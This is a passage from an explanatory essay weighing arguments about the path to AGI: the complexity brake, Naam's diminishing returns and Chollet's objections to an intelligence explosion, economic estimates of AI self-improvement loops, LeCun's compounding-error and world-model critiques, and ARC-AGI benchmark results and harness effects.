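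They put most weight on the difficulty of understanding the brain. Kurzweil's timetable would need "a massive acceleration of our scientific progress" in studying it, they wrote in a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, but they expected progress to slow because of what they called the *complexity brake*. The closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation among neurons they find, so understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more", according to a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). If so, doubling the effort would not double the rate of discovery. Duplicating a brain would also require this understanding, because a working copy has to reproduce how neurons behave as well as how they connect, and researchers would have to find out which details matter. AI programs built from scratch were brittle at the time, and one that played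 excellent chess could not use that skill in any other game.

Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds*, complaining that Allen cited only an essay from 2001 and appeared not to have read the book whose title he had borrowed. His main argument was based on the size of the human genome, which holds about 50 million bytes when compressed. He attributed roughly half of that to the brain. A design of 25 million bytes cannot list a hundred trillion connections one by one, so Kurzweil concluded that the brain repeats a modest number of patterns many times and acquires the rest of its complexity by learning.

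The size of the genome limits how much design there is to discover, but it is little guide to how long the discovery will take. The rules of chess fit on a page, and players have studied their consequences for centuries. Kurzweil's point about learning has held up better, because AI companies later created their software from scratch by having it learn. A fairly short program can train a language model. Over trillions of tokens, it compares each predicted token with the actual next one and slightly adjusts every parameter to reduce the error. This requires no theory of how people reason, just as farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

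Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He was writing about brain scans, but his objection also holds for training on text. The premise that understanding must come first was false, at least for machines that write software and prove theorems, though whether training can produce AGI is a separate dispute.

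The complexity brake still describes a real difficulty. Understanding has lagged behind machines that already exist, as Chris Olah's remark about growing AI systems rather than making them suggests. For anyone worried about keeping control, this is worse than the situation Allen and Greaves predicted, in which nobody could build the machine until somebody understood it.

### Whether each better mind is harder to build

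Ramez Naam, a novelist and former Microsoft engineer, believed that people could build minds in software but doubted that one smarter machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. His essay *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first published in early 2014, disputed Vinge's claim that smarter machines would create still smarter ones in ever shorter times. Naam argued that the difficulty of designing a mind probably rises faster than the designer's ability. He drew a comparison with chemistry, where simulating a drug inside the body was still hard even though computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times since the 1950s. An exact calculation is impractical for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods take work proportional to the square of the system's size, so doubling the size quadruples the work.

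Suppose that designing intelligence is like that. The numbers here are only illustrative, since intelligence has no agreed unit. Let a mind of intelligence *I* do *I* units of design work a year, and let building such a mind take *I*² units. A human team at level 1 needs four years to do the 4 units of work required for a system at level 2. In the next four years that system does 8 units of work, enough to build a successor at level √8, or 2.83. That successor does 11.3 units in four years and builds a system at level 3.36. Each level is twice the square root of the one before, so the sequence approaches 4 but never passes it. The two successors improve on their predecessors by about 40 and 19 per cent, the same gains Naam gives. He also concludes that the first system's intelligence would at most double.

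If a system of level *I* takes *I* units to build, the team builds its level-2 system in two years, and each later generation doubles the level in another two. The table shows the results under other assumptions, with each generation taking as long as the human team took.

| Assumption | First system | Second | Third | Fourth | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost *I*², each design starts afresh | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | Levels off at 4 |
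| Cost *I*^1.1, each design starts afresh | 2 | 3.76 | 6.66 | 11.2 | Levels off at 2,048 |
| Cost *I* | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Keeps doubling |
| Cost *I*², earlier design work carries over | 2 | 3.46 | 5.09 | 6.80 | Gains approach 2 per generation |
| Cost *I*², with as many copies as the system's level | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Keeps doubling |

Naam wrote that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty of increasing intelligence rises linearly "or very close to linearly" with intelligence. With an exponent of 1.1, the sequence levels off, but only after intelligence has risen about two thousandfold, which most people would call a takeoff. The conclusion therefore depends on the exponent, which nobody has measured. In a friendly rebuttal, *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compared the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, a chain of probabilities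 whose values nobody knows precisely.

The choice of scale also affects the result. An earlier version of Naam's essay, which Gwern quotes, claimed that an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. That figure is √2 divided by 2, and it assumes the AI can do 2 units of work, enough to build a system at level 1.41. On the same assumption, the human team could have done only 1 unit of work and built a system at level 1. In effect, the AI gets one year where its makers had four. With the same four years, it could build a successor 41 per cent better than itself instead of 30 per cent worse, which is the calculation in Naam's revised text.

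The argument also assumes, less obviously, that a mind twice as intelligent does exactly twice the design work. If it did four times as much, perhaps because it could tell which designs were not worth trying, this would offset the increasing work each improvement requires, and each generation would be twice as intelligent as the last.

In Naam's simple version, every generation also starts from nothing, whereas engineers normally improve the previous design. If earlier work carries over, the sequence in the illustration never levels off, though growth is steady and not explosive. Software can also be copied. Two copies of the level-2 system, then four of the level-4 system, would keep the doubling going, provided that the copies lose nothing by working together and their owner can pay for the chips. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam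 has since argued that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. Even the doubling rows of the table fall short of what Vinge described, because their generations do not get shorter.

Naam's real-world example was Intel. The company used tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. Chips improved enormously, but the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. Each doubling of chip density requires over 18 times the research staff needed in the early 1970s, according to research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues cited in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026). The loop in chip design did not sustain itself, and Intel and its rivals kept up the pace by hiring. But a better processor could not replace the people who designed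 it, so the example leaves open what happens when an AI can do its designers' work.

Naam also thought companies had little incentive to build strong AI, because nobody wants a car or a search engine with opinions of its own. This argument has held up poorly because it treated general ability and sentience as one product. Companies turned out to have a very large incentive to sell general ability, with or without sentience.

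### Chollet's case that intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google and later known for his ARC tests of reasoning, rejected the idea of a mind improving itself alone. In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence is always fitted to particular problems, a body and an environment. In his view, much of people's intelligence lies outside their heads, in language, books, tools and other people, so a person with a modern brain who grew up in the wild would not reinvent mathematics. No single human brain has ever designed a better one, and Chollet saw no reason why a single AI should. He argued that civilisation improves itself slowly and collectively, and gave science as the best example of a self-improving system. The number of scientists and their computing power have grown exponentially, but he judged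 that progress has been roughly linear, because later discoveries are harder and large fields are difficult to coordinate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the explosion hypothesis, replied within two weeks. He granted that no mind can be good at every conceivable problem, but argued that real-world problems have much in common. Human brains turned out to be useful for rocketry although rockets played no part in their evolution. He added that a chimpanzee raised among books and tools does not become an engineer. Surroundings may be necessary, but differences between brains also matter very much, and Chollet's example of a person in the wild varies only the surroundings.

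In games, an AI system can sometimes generate the experience it learns from. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* recounts how AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, mastered chess after four hours of training by playing against itself. Each game ended in a definite result, so the program never had to wait for feedback from the outside world. A new drug, by contrast, has to be tested in patients for years before anyone knows whether it works.

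The Korea Times piece supports Chollet's view with a historical example. Los Alamos, where many of the best physicists alive worked on the atomic bomb, accounted for 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent. Reed (2026) goes further in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, arguing that a system gets good at solving problems only if it has a source of them, and that for general ability this source is slow, expensive work in the real world.

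These points are strong arguments against the idea that an AI could become supreme at everything without leaving a data centre, but weaker ones against rapid improvement in AI research, where an experiment is a program running on chips the company already owns. Chollet's argument is compatible with a fast cycle of self-improvement in that field and slower change outside it.

### Measuring the loop

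By 2026 there was data on that one field. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating even if staff and computing power stopped growing. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. If a 1 per cent rise in efficiency makes new improvements arrive more than 1 per cent faster, progress accelerates by itself. At exactly 1 per cent, efficiency grows at a constant rate, and below that its growth rate falls. In Bloom's work, older industries, from farming to semiconductors, are well below that threshold.

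The economists apply the test to AI by multiplying three quantities. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. The first quantity is the return to research, which is about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability better algorithms add. The economists measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The third is how much each extra point raises the productivity of research, which must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for the product to exceed 1.

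The economists estimate that the actual figure is 9 per cent, and conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9 per cent per point, compounded over the 16 points. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, surveyed a broader group of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those gains would mean only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

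Such surveys are unreliable. Anthropic relied on one in a February 2026 risk report, and METR (2026) responded that the survey provided little evidence, citing its small sample, the framing of its questions and earlier research showing that people judge their own gains badly.

Using figures from inside the AI companies, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. OpenAI had published a record of how often its models completed internal research tasks without human help. They completed 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and their success rate fell to 80 per cent on tasks of about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam would have expected a comparable model to reach 80 per cent on tasks of around four hours, sixteen times as long.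 He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, so part of the gap may come from the kind of work. Still, the models quite often needed human help with short tasks, and automated research would need to string many longer ones together.

Anthropic reported in the same month that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Naam noted that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent but completed none of it autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a project that Claude leads under supervision can still involve a lot of human correction. Anthropic's published estimates of the overall speedup also fell short of a doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi, cites estimates of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5.

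METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October, and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that about 80 per cent of it came from AI. Naam's essay had argued that there was no sign yet of progress speeding up. METR's higher figure includes unreleased Anthropic models, which Naam could not have counted.

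Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's cautions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Given these doubts, METR put the true multiple between 1.3 and 3. In informal polls, staff claimed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers very little weight because a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

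The pace of progress could really double without the loop becoming self-sustaining. If each gain in capability leads, through better research, to another half as large (a loop strength, *k*, of 0.5), capability grows twice as fast as it would without the loop, but only while staff and computing power keep growing at their usual rate. If that outside growth stopped, progress would slow. Cunningham and colleagues' model implies that the loop eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *k*) and becomes self-sustaining only when *k* passes 1. If AI caused four-fifths of the rise that METR found, *k* is roughly 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues' own estimate, 9 per cent against a threshold of 15, makes it 0.6. Naam estimated that the loop would have to become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts *k* at 0.1 to 0.2 and would speed progress up by no more than 25 per cent. METR's result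 therefore suggests that his estimate of the loop's strength was too low, although he was right that it was not yet self-sustaining. The comparison is rough, and Cunningham himself works at METR, so these estimates are not fully independent.

The strength of the loop is also changing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Zvi suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full automation of AI research less than a year away. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, where they went from failing at four-digit sums to solving famous problems in about three years. He reasons that both fields reward persistence in picking up easy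 gains that people have missed. Noahpinion counters with a finding by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

Extrapolating from early gains can fail when AI speeds up only part of the work. If training a model involves two processes of 50 hours each, and AI can speed up only one of them, the total can't fall below 50 hours, so efficiency at most doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and its early months would look much like the start of an explosion. They also point out that some improved algorithms help only in larger training runs, which require more chips.

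Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that better evidence has to come from experiments. A company could, for example, give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare how far each team gets. Only the leading developers could run such experiments at the scale that matters, and they have a reason to keep the results to themselves. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts to METR's report partly by saying that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

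## Arguments that language models cannot get there

Faster AI research will lead to AGI only if the methods researchers are improving can produce it. Yann LeCun thinks scaling language models cannot produce AGI. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a lecture at Harvard, he argued that errors accumulate as a model writes, that text holds too little information about the world, and that the models lack parts that reasoning and planning require.

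### Compounding error

Language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they produce one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. LeCun pictures the possible answers as paths through a tree, with the correct ones in one small region. Let *e* be the probability that any given token leaves that region. If errors are independent and cannot be undone, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 1 per cent, that probability is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000. LeCun called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In posts that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he accepted that training can reduce *e* but denied that it can eliminate the problem. By September 2025 his slides stated that the formula assumes independent errors, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

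Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions: that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that a wrong token cannot be corrected. Independence matters less than one might expect. With an error rate of 1 per cent, an answer of 1,000 tokens contains ten errors on average, but if all the errors fall in one answer out of ten, the other nine are perfect. The argument depends mainly on the assumption that errors cannot be corrected. The table shows the chance of a correct answer if a model gets 1 per cent of tokens wrong but corrects some of them.

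| Share of errors repaired | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | Practically nil |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a model repairs only a fixed share of its errors, its chance of success still falls as answers get longer, but more slowly. To keep the same chance on an answer ten times as long, it has to cut its rate of unrepaired errors to a tenth. But the chance need not keep falling if the model can recover at any point and only the end result counts. Miranda suggests treating a model as either on track or off track at each step of an answer. If it goes off track with probability 1 per cent at each step and returns with probability 20 per cent, its chance of being on track settles at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95 per cent, however long the answer. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis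 to test on real systems.

A model cannot delete a token it has already written, but it can correct a mistake in the text that follows. Some researchers still treat the inability to delete as a basic weakness, and *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes an early error as one that the model itself cannot roll back. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, the writer Gwern pointed out that a model working through a problem in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. If a correct answer may contain a corrected mistake, making that mistake does not take the output outside LeCun's region of correct answers. His *e* is then the rate of errors that are never corrected. That rate may be far below the rate of visible errors, and his slides do not include an estimate of it.

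*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a long and very simple task. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but when they had to answer directly, even the best fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. The models also made more mistakes later when the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, and larger models were no less susceptible. This is worse than LeCun's formula predicts, because the formula assumes a constant error rate.

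*Thinking models*, which write out their working before they answer, did not show this effect. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not complete four steps in a single turn. Its thinking version, R1, completed over 100, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100. Companies train such models with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. If checking and correcting help an attempt succeed, training makes the model do both more often. R1 still writes one token at a time, so this improvement did not require the redesign that LeCun thought necessary.

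Sinha and colleagues also use the formula to argue for scaling. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it has an even chance of completing ln 0.5/ln *p* steps without error, which is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. This gain of 0.9 percentage points would look trivial in a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

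Engineers can also correct errors from outside the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs that takes just over a million moves with 20 disks. Each call to a language model handled one move, and the system kept sampling answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each call gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, the right answer wins the vote with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). With *p* at 99 per cent, a lead of three votes would give about a one in three chance of a perfect run, and a lead of four would give 99 per cent. The system made no errors in over a million steps. But the researchers defined the steps in advance, and voting helps only where the right answer is the most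 common one, which is often not the case when a model lacks a fact, because it tends to make the same mistake every time.

The Riemann hypothesis proof is an even clearer case. Suppose each of its roughly 17.4 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unrepaired error. The chance that proof-checking programs would accept every line would be about one in 36 million. Checking and rewriting must have removed errors along the way.

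Most work has no such checker, and sometimes the prompt does not determine the correct answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the right output that the prompt resolves. If someone asks for a letter to "my sister" without giving her name, a larger model cannot supply it, though access to an address book might. This ceiling applies to every architecture, including LeCun's, so it is not a reason to abandon language models. The paper also derives an upper limit on accumulated error when each token depends mainly on its neighbours, as in much computer code, but only a lower limit for free-form writing, where tokens depend on distant ones.

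Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only a few "key" tokens carry much risk of error. They cite a finding that about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and they expect errors on the rest to become negligible. If only 90 tokens in 1,000 carried a 1 per cent risk of error each, the chance of success would be 40 per cent, compared with 0.004 per cent if all 1,000 did. They also suggest that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which would end the exponential decline in the chance of success. But if the share stayed at 9 per cent, the number would grow in proportion to the text, and the decline would be slower but still exponential. They acknowledge that their model synthesises other people's evidence and that they have not fitted it to data.

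The evidence is less reassuring for AI agents on long tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that agents might succeed less often on longer tasks because they have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. In 2026 he changed his mind and concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish such a decline. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1 per cent risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 10 per cent. The attempts that last longest will mostly be on the safer tasks, so the average failure rate falls over time even though each task's rate is constant.

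Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these effects. Using METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence that the failure rate declines for any model. For five leading models in the older data set, he found some evidence against a decline. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR obtained the human working times. Longer tasks may also be harder per minute of work. So errors may still compound over a long project, even though LeCun's formula poorly describes how a model writes an answer.

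### What a child sees

LeCun's second argument is that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because a four-year-old has already taken in more data through sight than nearly all the public text on the internet contains. In an interview covered by the Chinese news portal 新浪网 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he estimated that text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or 60 to 90 terabytes at 3 bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of about 115 terabytes.

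In LeCun's 2024 lecture, the child had taken in about 50 times as much data as the language model. The ratio has since fallen, partly because the text is now up to 4.5 times larger, but mostly because his figure for the data the optic nerves carry has dropped from 20 megabytes a second to 2. The child's advantage has almost disappeared, but LeCun's conclusion has not changed, so it can hardly have depended on the volume of data.

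Raw bytes are a poor measure of useful information. By LeCun's figures, a child who spends an hour facing a blank wall takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 24,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. Children born blind learn how the world works without any visual data. Children also start with a brain shaped by evolution, and they can push a cup off a table to see what happens. LeCun could reasonably reply that repetition in what a child sees is useful because it lets a learner pick out regularities, but this would mean that the content of the data matters more than the number of bytes. His architecture also discards much of the visual detail included in his comparison.

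LeCun's conclusion also applies only to systems trained solely on text. In a 2023 conversation with Andrew Ng, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he noted that GPT-4 had trained on some images, though he still thought its understanding of the world was extremely superficial. Video is also plentiful. His slides equate the child's 16,000 hours with half an hour of uploads to YouTube, so companies could quickly supply visual data if that were all machines lacked.

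The same Chinese article cites Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who thinks AI systems need to act in virtual environments to develop physical intuition. In a simulation, a program can find out what its own actions would do, which recorded video does not allow, and it can make far more attempts than a child could. However, what it learns is only as accurate as the simulated physics. Learning in simulations would answer the objection about text, but LeCun separately objects to the usual way of learning from images and video.

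### The missing parts

LeCun argues that language models lack a world model, the ability to plan, and lasting memory. He also objects that they use a fixed amount of computation on each token, however hard the question. Thinking models partly compensate by writing more tokens for harder problems. His 2024 slides also listed mathematics and the use of tools, such as search engines and calculators, among the things language models were not good at. Both judgements now look outdated, since agents work through tools and a language model has helped to produce a major proof. His point about memory is stronger. An agent can save notes and read them later, but its parameters do not change as it works, so it has to rely on the notes instead of becoming more skilled.

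LeCun proposes a system that plans by simulating possible actions. One module turns sensory input into a description of the present situation, and a world model predicts how a sequence of actions would change it. A cost module scores the predicted outcome against the task and a set of safety rules, and the system searches for the actions with the best score. It plans at several levels of detail. For a trip from New York University to Paris, the top-level plan would be to go to the airport, a lower-level plan would be to take a taxi, and the lowest would cover how to leave the office and reach the street.

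The main difficulty is learning the world model. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but the possible next frames of a video are far too numerous for that. If trees are moving in the wind, a model that has to predict every pixel must try to predict each leaf. LeCun's solution is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which predicts a summary of what is missing instead of the missing pixels. With video, training works as follows:

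1. Take a clip, *y*, and hide parts of it to make an incomplete version, *x*.
2. One neural network, called an encoder, turns *x* into a list of numbers, *s*ₓ. Another encoder turns *y* into a list, *s*ᵧ. These lists are the abstract representations.
3. A third network, the predictor, estimates *s*ᵧ from *s*ₓ and the position of the hidden parts. A version built for planning also takes in an action, and may take in a variable for whatever *x* leaves uncertain.
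4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between the estimate and *s*ᵧ.

Because only the lists of numbers have to match, the encoders can leave out the fluttering leaves and keep the fact that a ball has rolled behind a tree. According to *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), a set of notes on LeCun's proposal, the two encoders can differ, so *x* could be video and *y* sound. If both encoders gave the same numbers for every clip, the prediction would always be perfect but contain no information. To prevent this, LeCun and his colleagues add penalties when the numbers vary too little from clip to clip or duplicate one another.

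LeCun's 2024 slides report that JEPA models beat methods that reconstruct missing pixels at recognising images and actions in video. Researchers froze the trained encoder for these tests and trained only a small classifier on its output. PPC Land describes later work in which the video model's prediction error rose sharply when objects violated basic physics, and a related system, DINO-WM, planned how to manipulate objects. These results support LeCun's claim that predicting abstract representations works well for images and video. They are weaker evidence about text, which already omits most irrelevant detail, and they do not show that JEPA leads to general intelligence. In 2024 LeCun still listed planning under uncertainty and planning with an inaccurate world model among the unsolved problems.

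He has since taken this programme to AMI Labs and raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). The JEPA results above predate the company, so they are evidence for its approach but not for what it has achieved.

### What would count against each side

The case for scaling and reinforcement learning depends on models learning to notice and repair their mistakes, including on work that no program can check. R1's improvement at adding numbers doesn't settle whether they can, because sums are easy to check. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found newer agents markedly better at adapting to mistakes but still weak where they got no clear feedback. The case for scaling would be much weaker if more computing power and training kept raising scores on checkable problems but no longer reduced the rate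 of unrepaired errors on other work. Steadily longer time horizons on work without an automatic checker would be evidence against LeCun's position.

Researchers could test LeCun's claim about world models by training a JEPA model and an autoregressive model on the same video with the same computing power, then comparing how well each predicts physical events and plans actions in unfamiliar places. If the autoregressive model did as well, LeCun would lose his main reason for a redesign. If JEPA needed far less data and its advantage grew with scale, companies would have good reason to change their approach, though they might not have to give up language models. LeCun's plans include a system that works out what to say in abstract representations and uses a language model to put it into words. If such a hybrid reached AGI, LeCun and the supporters of scaling could still disagree about whether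 the world model or the language model was responsible.

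## Tests of what AI systems can do

Some sceptics have tried to settle the question of method by experiment. They give models problems that most people or a short computer program can solve, and present the failures as evidence of a missing ability. Newer models often then solve the same problems, and both sides have to decide how much the earlier failure and the later success each show about what the models can do.

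### Rules that nobody has practised

François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By that definition, a champion Go program need not be very intelligent, because its skill comes from an enormous amount of practice at one game. To measure intelligence, he needed problems that nobody could practise.

An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells by 30. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For instance, the rule might be to keep only the largest shape and move it to the bottom edge. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old ones is not enough. The rules use only ideas that small children understand, such as objects persisting or one shape being inside another,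 so education gives no advantage.

The first set, ARC-AGI-1, resisted language models for five years. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models trained only to predict text still did badly on the first set in March 2026. The breakthrough in 2024 came from having models do extra work while answering. OpenAI's early thinking models, o1 and o3, did this, as did the models of contest entrants, who trained them further on the examples in each puzzle and reached 53.5 per cent. Chollet had found a limit of training on text alone, but not of language models in general, since o1 and o3 are language models too.

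ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles whose rules combine several steps. People spend about 30 seconds on a puzzle in the first set and about 300 on one in the second. The best models scored about 3 per cent in May 2025, and the winners of that year's contest reached 24 per cent with a small model. In March 2026 the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* still put language models below 20 per cent and inferred that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are separate challenges. By July the best score was over 90 per cent.

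Some of this gain may have come from practice. A company can have a model invent similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, so ARC's format must have been in its training data. This doesn't show how much of its score came from familiarity and how much from better reasoning.

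The foundation therefore changed the format. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small, turn-based video games played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but gets no instructions, not even on how to win. The player must experiment to work out how things move and what the goal might be, and then plan. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

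The score rewards learning from few moves. If a typical successful player finishes a level in *h* moves and the model takes *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above the human standard. A model that takes twice as many moves as the player scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the easy first level is worth a fifteenth of the total. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.5 per cent. A model would get that score if it played the first level as well as a person in about one game out of 13 and finished no other levels. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

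The foundation describes the games as 100 per cent solvable by people, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but if its estimate is roughly right, Astra's score of 62.7 per cent was already above the average tester's.

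### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported both the lower figure and a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra on the same games. The scores differed because of the *harness*, the software that passes each picture of the game to the model and returns the model's move.

OpenAI had looked into this in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 per cent. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with *compaction*, in which the model continues from a summary of what came before. Sol's score on the public games rose from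 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while its "Provider Adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
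| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that these scores came from different harnesses and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large increase for two models released in the same year.

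The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because it treats them all alike. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the human testers could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. The adapter also gives the model no advice about the games. By contrast, researchers at Duke University built a harness while working on three of the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another.

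ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more moves than people even once they could finish the games, but with the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone, but it does not call Astra an AGI. It had warned at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

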